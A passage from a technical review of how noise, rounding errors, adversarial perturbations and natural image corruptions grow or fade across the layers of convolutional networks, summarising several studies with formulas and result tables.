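For ReLU, the slope is 1 on about half of the values and 0 on the rest, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. The common rule for initial weights sets $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which puts a ReLU network at the boundary. If there are no biases (constants added to each neuron's input), the squared size of the signal also changes by a factor of $\sigma_w^2/2$ per layer. Each layer then leaves the size of the existing relative error unchanged for any $\sigma_w$, and if each layer also adds a new independent error, the total relative error should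 grow as the square root of depth.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks with many channels. The boundary between the phases is the same. In the ordered phase all pixels drift towards the same value, and in the chaotic phase they lose their correlation with one another. But convolution also averages over neighbouring positions, so spatial patterns fade at different rates. Xiao and colleagues follow the covariances between pixels and find that a deviation from their long-run values shrinks by a factor of $e$ every

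$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\log(\chi\,\lambda_\omega)}$$

layers. Here $\lambda_\omega$, which is unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent, depends on how finely the deviation varies across the image. It is 1 for a uniform deviation and smaller in absolute value for all others.

For a one-dimensional kernel of width 3, $\lambda_\omega = (1 + 2\cos\omega)/3$, where $\omega$ is the spatial frequency. At the boundary, where $\chi = 1$, the depth scale is about 78 layers for a deviation that repeats every 32 pixels and less than one layer for one that repeats every 4 pixels. Only uniform deviations persist to any depth. By starting from kernels that preserve the size of every pattern, Xiao and colleagues avoided this loss and trained plain convolutional networks of 10,000 layers.

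Residual connections change how errors grow with depth. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2018) follows signal and noise through random networks, including convolutional ones. Without residual connections, either the signal collapses or the sensitivity to noise grows exponentially with depth. With both residual connections and batch normalisation, the sensitivity follows a power law. For example, going from 50 to 100 layers raises an error proportional to the square root of depth by 41%, while an error that grows by 10% per layer becomes 117 times as large.

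All these results assume that the weights are unrelated to the signal, an assumption that training undermines. Arora and colleagues found that trained layers respond more strongly to real images than to noise, which makes the gain lower than it would be with random weights. Error growth also varies between inputs. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* that some inputs can have large positive exponents even if the average is zero.

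Studies disagree about the direction in which training moves a network. In *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019), networks moved towards the edge of chaos as their accuracy improved, and they began to overfit once they crossed into the chaotic phase. Khromov and Singh found that sensitivity kept rising during training. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the largest stretch factor on the training data grew 63-fold. But that factor is absolute, so it rises whenever training enlarges the class scores, even if the relative error stays the same. Testing whether depth makes a trained network less tolerant of noise requires measuring relative error in trained networks of different depths.

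### Amplification through a whole network

Tarawneh's study makes this measurement. He added noise to every weight tensor and to every set of activations that enters a convolution or a fully connected layer, but not to the input image. If $x_i$ is the clean tensor (array of numbers) at one such site, the noisy version is

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \eta\,\text{rms}(x_i)\,\xi_i$$

where rms is the root mean square of the tensor's entries and $\xi_i$ is standard Gaussian noise, independent at each site. The stress level $\eta$ is thus relative: at $\eta = 0.1$, every tensor receives noise a tenth as large as its typical entry.

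The amplification $G$ is the relative change in the class scores $z$ per unit of noise, in the limit of very small noise:

$$G = \lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde{z}-z\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2}}$$

This version is flawed because adding the same number to all the scores changes $z$ but not the softmax probabilities. For his main results, Tarawneh therefore replaced the square root with $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, where KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the noisy probabilities are from the clean ones.

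Because the noise at different sites is independent, the squares of its effects add, as they do in the recurrence for independent errors:

$$G^2 = \sum_i q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\text{rms}(x_i)^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

$J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the entries of $x_i$, so $q_i$ measures how strongly noise at site $i$ alone would affect the output. The probability-based version has a similar sum.

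Depth adds sites. Suppose a relative error has the same effect on the output whichever hidden layer it enters, which amounts to a gain of 1. In a residual network where each block adds $s$ times its branch's output to the running signal, noise from the branch also enters multiplied by $s$, and its square by $s^2$. For $D$ blocks this gives the growth law

$$G^2 \approx G_0^2 + \kappa\,s^2 D$$

where $G_0^2$ covers the first and last layers and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the architecture and its width. A plain network behaves like $s = 1$, so $G$ eventually grows as $\sqrt{D}$. If the designer sets $s = 1/\sqrt{D}$, the factor $D$ cancels and amplification does not depend on depth.

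Tarawneh links $G$ to accuracy through the midpoint $\eta_c$, the stress level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to chance. To first order, the disturbance in the scores is proportional to $\eta G$. If accuracy depends only on this product, every network reaches its midpoint at the same value of $\eta G$. Across thirteen trained architectures, seven of them convolutional, that value averaged 1.45 and varied by about 14%, so

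$$\eta_c \approx \frac{1.45}{G}$$

A network with $G = 3$ should therefore lose half of its above-chance accuracy at a noise level of about 0.48. Measuring $G$ takes seconds and does not require labelled images. For comparison, the product was between 1.01 and 1.13 in four GPT-2 language models of 12 to 48 layers.

The formula works better than its derivation suggests. Midpoints typically lie at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.8, where a theory of very small noise cannot be expected to be accurate. The derivation also implies that the constant depends on the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. Yet when Tarawneh changed the training labels so that the median margin varied by up to a factor of five, the midpoint moved by at most 16%. The value 1.45 is therefore an empirical regularity. To check whether it applies to a network, Tarawneh tests whether $G$ is the same at different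 small noise levels. All his trained networks passed, but two small Pythia language models failed.

### Trained convolutional networks

Tarawneh trained the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They had 64 channels, 3 × 3 kernels and between 4 and 64 blocks. He fitted $G \propto D^{\rho}$ and $\eta_c \propto D^{-\alpha}$, so a positive exponent means depth makes the network more sensitive. If the value of $\eta G$ at the midpoint does not change with depth, the two exponents should be equal. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals, and the last column follows from $\alpha$.

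| Convolutional network | Amplification exponent ρ | Midpoint exponent α | Change in midpoint when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) | +1% |
| Residual, $s = 1/\sqrt{D}$ | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.01) | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) | +6% |
| Residual, $s = 1/\sqrt{8}$ | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.06) | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.02) | +4% |
| Residual, $s = 1$ | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | −1% |
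| Plain, identity-initialised | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | −10% |
| Residual, normalised before each convolution | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | +4% |
| Plain, normalised after each convolution | −0.36 (−0.59 to −0.12) | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) | +11% |

Most of these networks did not become more sensitive with depth, although the growth law predicts an exponent near 0.5 for deep plain networks. The assumption of a gain of 1 therefore does not hold here. Tarawneh concludes that training moves standard convolutional networks towards mild attenuation, in which errors from early layers shrink slightly before they reach the output.

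Amplification grew in only two of the designs. In residual networks with unscaled branches ($s = 1$), the exponent of 0.09 implies that $G$ rose by about a fifth from 8 to 64 blocks, although the midpoint hardly moved. Only the identity-initialised networks, whose kernels each start training by passing their input on unchanged, clearly lost noise tolerance. Their midpoint dropped by about 28% over the same range.

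The growth law fit fully connected networks better. Their $G^2$ rose roughly linearly with depth, and the amplification exponents were 0.55 for plain networks, 0.29 for residual networks with a fixed $s = 1/\sqrt{8}$, and −0.06 for residual networks with $s = 1/\sqrt{D}$. The two residual designs are identical at 8 layers, so the difference between them comes from how the branches are scaled, not from the presence of shortcuts. Plain networks 32 neurons wide lost tolerance faster than their amplification predicted, with a midpoint exponent of 0.70, but at a width of 128 the two exponents nearly agreed. Because most of the convolutional exponents are close to zero, their agreement is a weaker test of the theory than the fully connected results. For convolutional networks, the near-constant value of $\eta G$ at the midpoint is stronger evidence, since it predicts the midpoint itself and not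 just its trend.

Tarawneh made separate predictions for networks with layer normalisation. When normalisation precedes each convolution in a residual network, every branch adds an output of similar size to a signal that grows as the square root of the number of blocks so far. Block $l$ therefore contributes about $1/l$ to $G^2$. Over 64 blocks, the contributions total about 4.7 times the first, instead of 64 times, so sensitivity should barely depend on depth. The measurements agreed, and the number of bits at which accuracy fell halfway to chance also stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 from 8 to 64 blocks. For plain networks with normalisation after each convolution, he predicted that sensitivity would grow with depth, before allowing for the effects of training, but it did not grow in the trained networks.

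That last result is hard to interpret because the deepest of these networks had barely learned the task. Their clean accuracy was 54% at 32 blocks and 27% at 64 blocks, compared with 10% for random guessing. At 64 blocks, $\eta G$ at the midpoint was 0.68, less than half the usual value. Undertraining also distorted results for the unscaled residual networks. After 15 passes through the training data, each doubling of depth raised the required precision by 0.30 bits, while the predicted increase was 0.04 bits. After 30 passes, the measured increase was 0.08 bits.

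In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, Yu and Tomasi (2019) found that on CIFAR-10, most layers of 20-layer and 32-layer residual networks had larger layer cushions, and so lower noise sensitivity, than those of plain networks. This is compatible with the finding that unscaled residual networks amplify errors, because Yu and Tomasi compared designs at the same depth, while Tarawneh's exponents describe how one design changes with depth. A residual network can be less sensitive than a plain one at 20 layers and still become more sensitive as layers are added.

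Yu and Tomasi's measure also favours residual networks. In simplified networks, a shortcut is equivalent to adding 1 to certain kernel weights. They left out these added 1s when they calculated the size of the weights, reasoning that only the rest of each weight is subject to change. Leaving them out raises the cushion.

Tarawneh's convolutional results come from small, briefly trained networks and one image dataset, with three training runs per design. The plain networks had at most 16 blocks, and none of the networks used batch normalisation. Clean accuracy was often between 60% and 80%, while Yu and Tomasi's networks reached 87% to 89% on the same images. The experiments added no noise to the input image, so $G$ does not directly predict how a network performs on a noisy photograph. Real rounding errors were up to about 1.5 times as harmful as Gaussian noise of the same size, and about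 twice as harmful in the worst-trained networks.

### Training with noise

Noise-aware training adds noise to a network during training so that the network learns to tolerate it. *Noisy Machines* (2020) combines this with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. In experiments that included ImageNet, the resulting networks tolerated up to about twice as much noise as those trained with the best earlier methods.

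Tarawneh found that noise-aware training helps less as networks get deeper. It raised the midpoint by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 in shallow networks of every type he trained this way. In residual convolutional networks with unscaled branches, the factor fell from 2.0 at 8 blocks to 1.0, or no benefit, at 64. Too little training caused part of this decline. With twice as many passes through the data, the factor was 1.95 at 8 blocks and 1.44 at 64, so about half of the decline remained. He tested noise-aware training on no other convolutional design, and the longer experiment had only two runs at each depth.

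The decline also appeared in a vision transformer, where the factor fell from 2.0 at 2 layers to 1.67 at 16, and in plain fully connected networks, where the benefit had disappeared by 24 layers. Tarawneh looked for the cause in the fully connected networks. Noise-aware training lowered the gain on rounding error inherited from earlier layers from 1.01–1.05 per layer to 0.96–0.98. Over 24 layers, a gain of 1.03 doubles an error, while a gain of 0.97 halves it.

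Noise-aware training cut $G^2$ to between 30% and 40% of its former value at every depth, so amplification does not explain the lost benefit. However, the predicted output disturbance $\eta G$ at which accuracy collapsed fell from 1.03 times that of ordinary networks of the same depth at 4 layers to 0.59 times at 24 layers. This collapse happens under large perturbations, which the first-order theory does not describe, and its cause is still unknown.

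## Which input disturbances grow and which fade

Tarawneh's experiments used clean input images. Published measurements of disturbances in the input seem to conflict. Liao and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations grow as they pass through a network, while Arora and colleagues found that random noise fades.

### Two layer profiles

Liao and colleagues measured the relative layer error $E_l$ in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for attacked images and, as a baseline, for images with Gaussian noise. The attack took four small steps, each chosen to mislead three networks at once, including Inception v3, and changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 256. The relative error for attacked images grew along the layers and ended far above that for noisy images. These averages cover only 30 images, which is enough to establish a large gap at the top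 of the network but not the exact error at any one layer.

Arora and colleagues tested a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, which classified 92% of validation images correctly. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaled to 10% of that input's norm, and tracked the relative error through the layers above. The error fell rapidly from each starting layer they tried.

Arora and colleagues explain the fading by extending the noise sensitivity of a single layer to a stack of layers. When noise is small, few ReLUs switch on or off, so the stack acts on the noise almost like a single matrix. They measured how strongly this matrix responds to the real signal compared with random noise, and how far the stack departs from the matrix approximation. In VGG-19, the response to the signal stayed stronger over several layers, and the departures were small.

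The experiments differ in network, dataset, norm and where the disturbance enters, so only their trends are comparable. But Liao and colleagues sent both attacks and Gaussian noise through the same network, so the choice of network cannot explain the gap between those two profiles. Maheshwari and colleagues measured a gap in the same direction in VGG-19. However, random perturbations also grew in their ImageNet experiment, so the fading that Arora and colleagues observed does not always occur with random noise, even in VGG-19.

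### Less pixel noise, no better accuracy

Liao and colleagues ran denoising experiments that separate the size of a perturbation from its effect. They trained one denoiser to make each attacked image match the clean image pixel by pixel, and another to make Inception v3 produce the same class scores for the denoised image as for the clean one. The table gives the remaining pixel error and Inception v3's accuracy.

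| Images | Pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 76.7% |
| Clean, after the pixel-trained denoiser | 0.0150 | 75.3% |
| Attack computed on another network | 0.0451 | 41.0% |
| Attack aimed at Inception v3 | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Same attack at a quarter of the strength | 0.0177 | 14.5% |
| Full-strength attack, after the pixel-trained denoiser | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| Full-strength attack, after the score-trained denoiser | Larger than before denoising | 69.2% |

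The pixel-trained denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel error, yet accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error was about as large as the quarter-strength attack, which was enough to mislead the network. The denoiser introduced an error of nearly the same size into clean images, but accuracy on those dropped by only 1.4 percentage points.

The score-trained denoiser raised accuracy to 69.2%, although its images differed more from the clean ones than the attacked images did. In the layer profiles, its error at the top layer was close to that of Gaussian noise. Liao and colleagues compared the noise that each denoiser subtracted with the noise that the attack had added. The pixel-trained denoiser removed only part of the attack, while the score-trained one overshot on average and added much unrelated noise. They conclude that the score-trained denoiser partly cancels the attack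 and partly adds changes that make the image easier to classify.

A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet, raising its accuracy under the full-strength attack from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. The two networks therefore seem to be sensitive to many of the same perturbations. The overlap between networks is only partial, though, because attacks computed on Inception v4 did much less damage to Inception v3 than attacks computed on Inception v3 itself.

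These accuracies do not measure security, because the attacker in these tests did not know about the denoiser. An attacker who knows about it can compute a new perturbation that takes it into account.

### Why direction matters

For a small perturbation $\delta$ of an image made up of $d$ numbers, the margin between the two highest class scores changes by about $g\cdot\delta$. Here $g$ is the gradient, the list of the margin's derivatives with respect to each pixel value. The size of the change depends on how well $\delta$ lines up with $g$:

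$$\text{aligned: } \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert \qquad\quad \text{random: typically } \frac{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so random noise must be about 55 times as large as an aligned perturbation to change the margin by the same amount. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the factor is about 388.

This accounts for both layer profiles. An attacker uses the gradient of the whole network, so the perturbation in each layer's output tends to point in a direction that later layers are sensitive to. Random noise isn't aligned in this way, and trained layers respond more strongly to the signal, so the noise can shrink relative to it.

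The calculation treats the network as linear, which is accurate only for small perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate one predicted class from another, are not too curved. Its bounds also cover a case between random noise and the worst-case perturbation, in which the attacker is limited to a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the part of the gradient that lies in this subspace typically has $\sqrt{m/d}$ times the gradient's full length, so the attacker needs a perturbation $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest one that works. With 30 dimensions out of 3,072, the factor is about 10, compared with about 55 for a single random direction. A perturbation can therefore be far more harmful than random noise without lining up exactly with the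 gradient.

### Feature maps under attack

The growth of an adversarial perturbation is visible in a network's feature maps. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean and attacked photographs. In one example, the attack made the network mistake a digital clock for a space heater. The feature map for the clean image was active mainly around meaningful parts of the picture, while the map for the attacked image was also active in many irrelevant regions, although the two photographs looked nearly the same.

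Xie and colleagues then added blocks to a ResNet-152 that smooth the feature maps by averaging values from different positions. They trained networks on attacked images with and without these blocks. Even blocks that took a plain average of neighbouring values helped. Against a ten-step attack, the smoothing blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7%. This modest gain is consistent with the idea that noise in the feature maps contributes to the errors.

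The feature maps are only examples, and Xie and colleagues could easily see the noise in them but found it hard to measure. Adding a smoothing block changes the size and distribution of all the features, so it is hard to compare noise levels between networks. Dividing by the clean activations, as $E_l$ does, corrects for a uniform change in size but not for a change in distribution.

### A theorem for random convolutional networks

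*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist even in untrained convolutional networks. The network it studies sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a single score. For any fixed input $x$ whose values lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the predicted class with probability at least 95% over the random weights. If most of the $N$ input values are not close to zero, the step's length is at most a constant times $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{N}$. For 3,072 values, that is 1.8% of the input's norm times the constant, which the theorem does not specify.

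The proof has three main steps:

1. With high probability, the score is no larger than some constant $a$ in absolute value.
2. The gradient of the score has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. The gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$ from the input.

The score therefore changes at a rate of at least $2C/3$ along a path of length $2a/C$ that follows the gradient. The total change is at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the score changes sign. This argument uses a continuous path, but Daniely and Mehalel then show that a single step is also enough.

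The theorem requires random weights, a fixed number of layers, and convolutions that wrap around at the border. The number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next, and every layer, including the input, needs enough channels for the size of the image. An ordinary first layer turns three colour channels into 64, which may violate these channel conditions, depending on constants that the theorem does not specify. The activation function must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), covers ReLU and places no upper limit on the number of channels. However, the perturbations it guarantees are larger, and it gives no method for finding them.

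The theorem shows that adversarial vulnerability can arise without training, but it does not explain how error grows across the layers of Inception v3. Daniely and Mehalel also prove that each random convolution in their setting enlarges an error by at most a constant factor. In a large network with few layers, the perturbation therefore stays small relative to the feature maps. It still changes the prediction because the final score depends on a single direction in the last feature map, and the perturbation lines up with that direction. In the trained Inception v3, by contrast, the relative error had grown large before the final layer.

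### Where natural corruptions fall

Blur, fog, sensor noise and image compression are not computed to mislead a network, but most of them change an image more in some directions than in others. For example, if blur softens the edge in the 3 × 3 image with rows 9, 9, 0, so that each row becomes 9, 4.5, 0, the image changes by 35% in Euclidean norm. The edge kernel's output changes from 0, 18 to 9, 9 in both rows, a relative error of 71%. Random noise of the same size would typically produce an error of about 41%, and the worst possible perturbation would produce one of 92%.

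Blur does more damage than random noise here because it removes the detail that the edge kernel detects. Other natural disturbances can do less damage. For example, a uniform change in brightness does not affect the kernel's output. The effects of natural corruptions therefore vary widely, depending on what the layers respond to.

Noise and blur also change activations in different ways. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2020) plots how often activations of each size occurred in a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer. Noise and other corruptions that add fine patterns produced unusually large activations, because kernels responded strongly to the noise itself. Blur produced weaker activations, which were harder to filter out because they overlapped with those from clean images.

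*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) also found that noise and blur had opposite effects in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise pet breeds. The study measured the energy of the background features after adding them together. The strongest noise reduced this energy from 0.00351 to 0.00150, while the strongest blur raised it to 0.00559 and cut accuracy from 87.6% to 25.9%. Hossain and colleagues used a different measure, so their apparently opposite result need not conflict with this one. Noise can make individual activations larger while making them less consistent with one another, so that their sum shrinks.

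### Layer measurements at rising severity

Researchers usually test natural corruptions with standard image sets such as ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise and fog, at five levels of severity. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, used the same 15 kinds to measure how a ResNet-18 responds at different depths. They called a feature robust if the change in the feature, divided by the change in the image, stayed below a threshold. The share of robust features fell from the early layers to the deep ones under all 15 corruptions.

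The ratio used by Yang and colleagues differs from the relative layer error because it does not divide by the size of the clean activations. In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 matrix, their ratio would rise to 2.2 even though the relative error falls. Their result therefore shows that absolute changes grow with depth, but not whether they grow faster than the signal, so it does not necessarily contradict the fading of Gaussian noise in VGG-19.

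Yang and colleagues also tested whether the early features affect later layers. They ranked the channels of the first stage by robustness, switched off either the more or the less robust half, and trained a new final classification layer on clean images. Networks that kept the more robust half lost less accuracy under corruption, both at intermediate depths and at the output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the early features directly.

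Yang and colleagues' training method, which replaces the less stable kernels with altered copies of the more stable ones, also worked best early in the network. Applying it to the first stage of ResNet-18 raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.8%. Applying it at the deepest position they tried lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Accuracy on clean images also fell there, from 69.2% to 66.5%, so part of the loss at that depth was unrelated to corruption.

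*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) gives figures for each severity level but not for each layer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "has wings", and then uses them to predict the class. Its image encoder need not be convolutional, so the results serve only as a comparison. The table shows accuracy and the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

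| Corruption | Similarity, severity 1 | Similarity, severity 5 | Accuracy, severity 1 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.59 | 59% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 0.89 | 0.68 | 61% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.74 | 62% | 31% |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.75 | 60% | 33% |

If the clean and corrupted representations have the same length, a cosine similarity of $c$ corresponds to a relative error of $\sqrt{2-2c}$. For Gaussian noise, this error would then rise from 53% at severity 1 to 91% at severity 5. Different corruptions with the same similarity also had roughly the same accuracy. Gaussian noise at severity 3 and fog at severity 5 both gave a similarity of 0.75, with accuracies of 36% and 33%.

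Gaussian noise did the most damage at the highest severity, although random noise should be less harmful than a structured disturbance of the same size. This result does not test that expectation, because corruptions at the same severity level can change the pixels by different amounts, and enough random noise can do great damage.

Studies of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, found similar trends. In *HOLE* (2025), Gaussian noise disrupted a late layer more than motion blur or JPEG compression did, and fog disrupted it least. Under the strongest noise, the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128. The clusters still contained mostly images of a single class, so the classes had split without merging.

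Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, tracked transformers' average activations from layer to layer and found that clean and corrupted images became easier to tell apart as the corruption grew more severe. They then trained small add-on modules to bring the hidden activations for heavily corrupted images closer to those for less corrupted ones. On the most severe corruptions of the CIFAR-100 image dataset, a version of this method raised one transformer's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, to 74.9%. This suggests that drift in the activations contributes to the errors, but the training also matched the final outputs, so the gain may not come from the hidden layers alone.

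None of these studies plots $E_l$ layer by layer for natural corruptions in a convolutional network, so it is still unknown whether blur or fog grows relative to the signal as it passes through such a network.

### Noise shaped like a corruption

The clearest evidence that natural corruptions shift activations in characteristic directions comes from *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small network of three convolutional and three fully connected layers on greyscale images of clothing. They then recorded how a disturbance changed the activations of the second convolutional layer and calculated the covariance of these changes, which describes how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. Finally, they added random noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained the later layers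 on clean images.

For comparison, they trained networks with noise that had the same total variance but less structure. The table shows accuracy under strong motion blur and under a strong adversarial attack.

| Noise added during retraining | Motion blur | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% |
| Independent, equal variance for all activations | 29% | 24% |
| Independent, variance matched to each activation | 29% | 34% |
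| Full covariance of the disturbance | 64% | 55% |

Noise helped against motion blur only when it matched how the activations vary together, not just how much each one varies. This means that blur shifts the features together in particular directions. These directions also differ between corruptions. Noise shaped like one natural corruption gave little or no protection against most others.

Noise shaped like one adversarial attack, by contrast, protected well against other attacks, and so did noise shaped like the effect of Gaussian noise in the image. At a high attack strength, accuracy was 33% with the Gaussian version and 25% with the attack version. The Gaussian version probably worked because the first two convolutions had already stretched the pixel noise along the directions to which they are most sensitive, which attacks also exploit.

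Preble and colleagues got the best results when they added the noise to a convolutional layer, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that early features matter most. But nothing Preble and colleagues tried protected the network against elastic distortion. They also ran the convolutional experiments on only one small network with an S-shaped activation function, so the size of the benefit may differ in deep ReLU networks.

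### Differences between architectures

Fiorentinos, in *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared nine convolutional architectures on brain scans with added Gaussian noise. At each layer, she trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only that layer's activations. High probe accuracy means information about the class is still present and easy to extract. She also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by comparing activations inside the tumour with those in the surrounding tissue.

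Under strong noise, the probe accuracy of VGG-16, VGG-19 and Xception rose with depth and approached 100% in the last layers. ResNet-50 recovered only partly. Inception v3, EfficientNet-B0 and especially DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, did worse. In VGG-19, the signal-to-noise ratio fell with depth while probe accuracy rose. This is compatible with the fading noise that Arora and colleagues observed in the same architecture, because Fiorentinos's ratio compares two regions of the same image rather than a noisy run with a clean one.

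Only weak evidence supports Fiorentinos's suggestion that shortcuts and dense connections carry noise past the layers that would otherwise filter it out. She used a single dataset and only Gaussian noise, and her architectures differ in many ways besides their connections. Xception was among the most robust networks even though it has residual connections. Yu and Tomasi also found that residual networks were less sensitive to noise than plain ones of the same depth.

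On the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the order of VGG and ResNet reverses. Yang and colleagues report a mean corruption error (lower is better) of 81.6 for VGG-19 and 76.7 for ResNet-50. A newer training recipe, with more varied images and longer training, lowered the same ResNet-50's error to 66.5. The change in training made about twice as much difference as the change in architecture.

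## Errors that arise inside the network: noise, approximate arithmetic and hardware faults

Noise in an image always enters at the first layer, but a rounding error or a faulty memory cell can disturb any layer. The layers most vulnerable to such errors depend on the kind of error. Small noise spread over a whole layer usually does the most harm near the input. A flipped bit can turn one number into an enormous one, and in some networks this kind of error does the least harm near the input. Tarawneh's amplification $G$ adds up the effects of noise at every site, so finding the fragile layers requires disturbing one layer at a time.

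### Noise in one layer at a time

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early theoretical reason to expect the first layers to be fragile. They traced a curve of inputs through random fully connected networks and proved that its expected length grows exponentially with depth if the weights are large enough. A disturbance introduced partway through the network should likewise grow exponentially with the number of layers remaining. They then added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Noise of magnitude 0.25 cut accuracy by 70 percentage points in the first layer but by barely 2 in the fifth.

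That result fits the theory but does not confirm it, because the curve's length is an absolute quantity and also grows when the signal does. Pooling and batch normalisation both shortened it. Tarawneh also found that errors from early layers shrink slightly in most trained convolutional networks, so exponential growth cannot be the general reason first layers are fragile.

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the effects of damaging different layers in more detail, using AlexNet, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The undamaged network placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet images. Setting a random half of the first layer's weights to zero cut this to 26.9%. Accuracy was 60.7% after the same damage to the second layer, and at least 70.8% after the same damage to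 any one of the other three convolutional layers. Removing whole kernels reduced accuracy more than removing the same share of scattered weights. The network lost over 95% of its accuracy when half of the first layer's kernels were removed.

They also added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the standard deviation of each layer's weights. In any layer above the second, noise with the same standard deviation as the weights reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The early layers were again more fragile.

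The number of layers after the damaged one does not fully explain this pattern. Cheney and colleagues point out that the damage hardly differed between the third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers, although it should have kept falling if depth were the full explanation. VGG-16 is a clearer counterexample. Its second layer has 14 layers after it, yet noise as large as that layer's weights reduced accuracy by only 3.6%.

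They suggest redundancy as another cause. The first layer receives only pixels, while higher layers combine many features that partly duplicate one another. The accuracy curves support this. Accuracy fell steadily from the start as they removed weights from AlexNet's first layer. In the higher convolutional layers, it held up until a large share of the weights was gone, then fell quickly. The fully connected layers tolerated even more damage. Removing 80% of the weights in the first two reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Those two layers had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

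The noise sensitivity $\psi$ that Arora and colleagues defined suggests a further cause. Random noise with the same standard deviation as a layer's weights creates a relative error of about $\sqrt{\psi/n}$ at the layer's output, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The layer multiplies random noise in its input by the same factor. A layer that responds strongly to the signal therefore tolerates noisy weights as well as noisy inputs. In VGG-19, training strengthened this response most from the eighth layer up, which would protect the upper layers' weights regardless of how many layers follow them.

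### Noise in the activations

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) injected noise into the activations instead of the weights, one layer at a time, and estimated the midpoint of the accuracy curve for each layer. In LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, layers near the input and output were sensitive to additive noise. Without batch normalisation, however, the last two layers were exceptionally robust. One reason is that the output layer has only ten values, so it receives little noise in total.

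These midpoints partly reflect the size of the activations. The noise had a fixed absolute strength, so a layer could tolerate more of it by making its signal larger. Networks trained with the noise did this when they had batch normalisation. Their average weights were 13 to 51 times as large as those of networks whose weights Borras and colleagues limited to between −1 and 1. Noise injected directly after a batch normalisation layer was harder to counteract in this way, because that layer keeps its output at a standard size.

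Larger activations don't protect against multiplicative noise, because the noise grows with the signal. Yet when networks with batch normalisation were trained with this noise, some layers tolerated a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ with a loss of no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. These networks had learned to make each activation either close to zero or clearly different from zero. Multiplying by random noise leaves a zero at zero and makes almost any other value huge, so later layers can still tell the two apart. Borras and colleagues supported this explanation by replacing the values in each cluster with a single number, which hardly changed accuracy. The last few layers weren't protected in this way because too few layers followed them to decode the signal.

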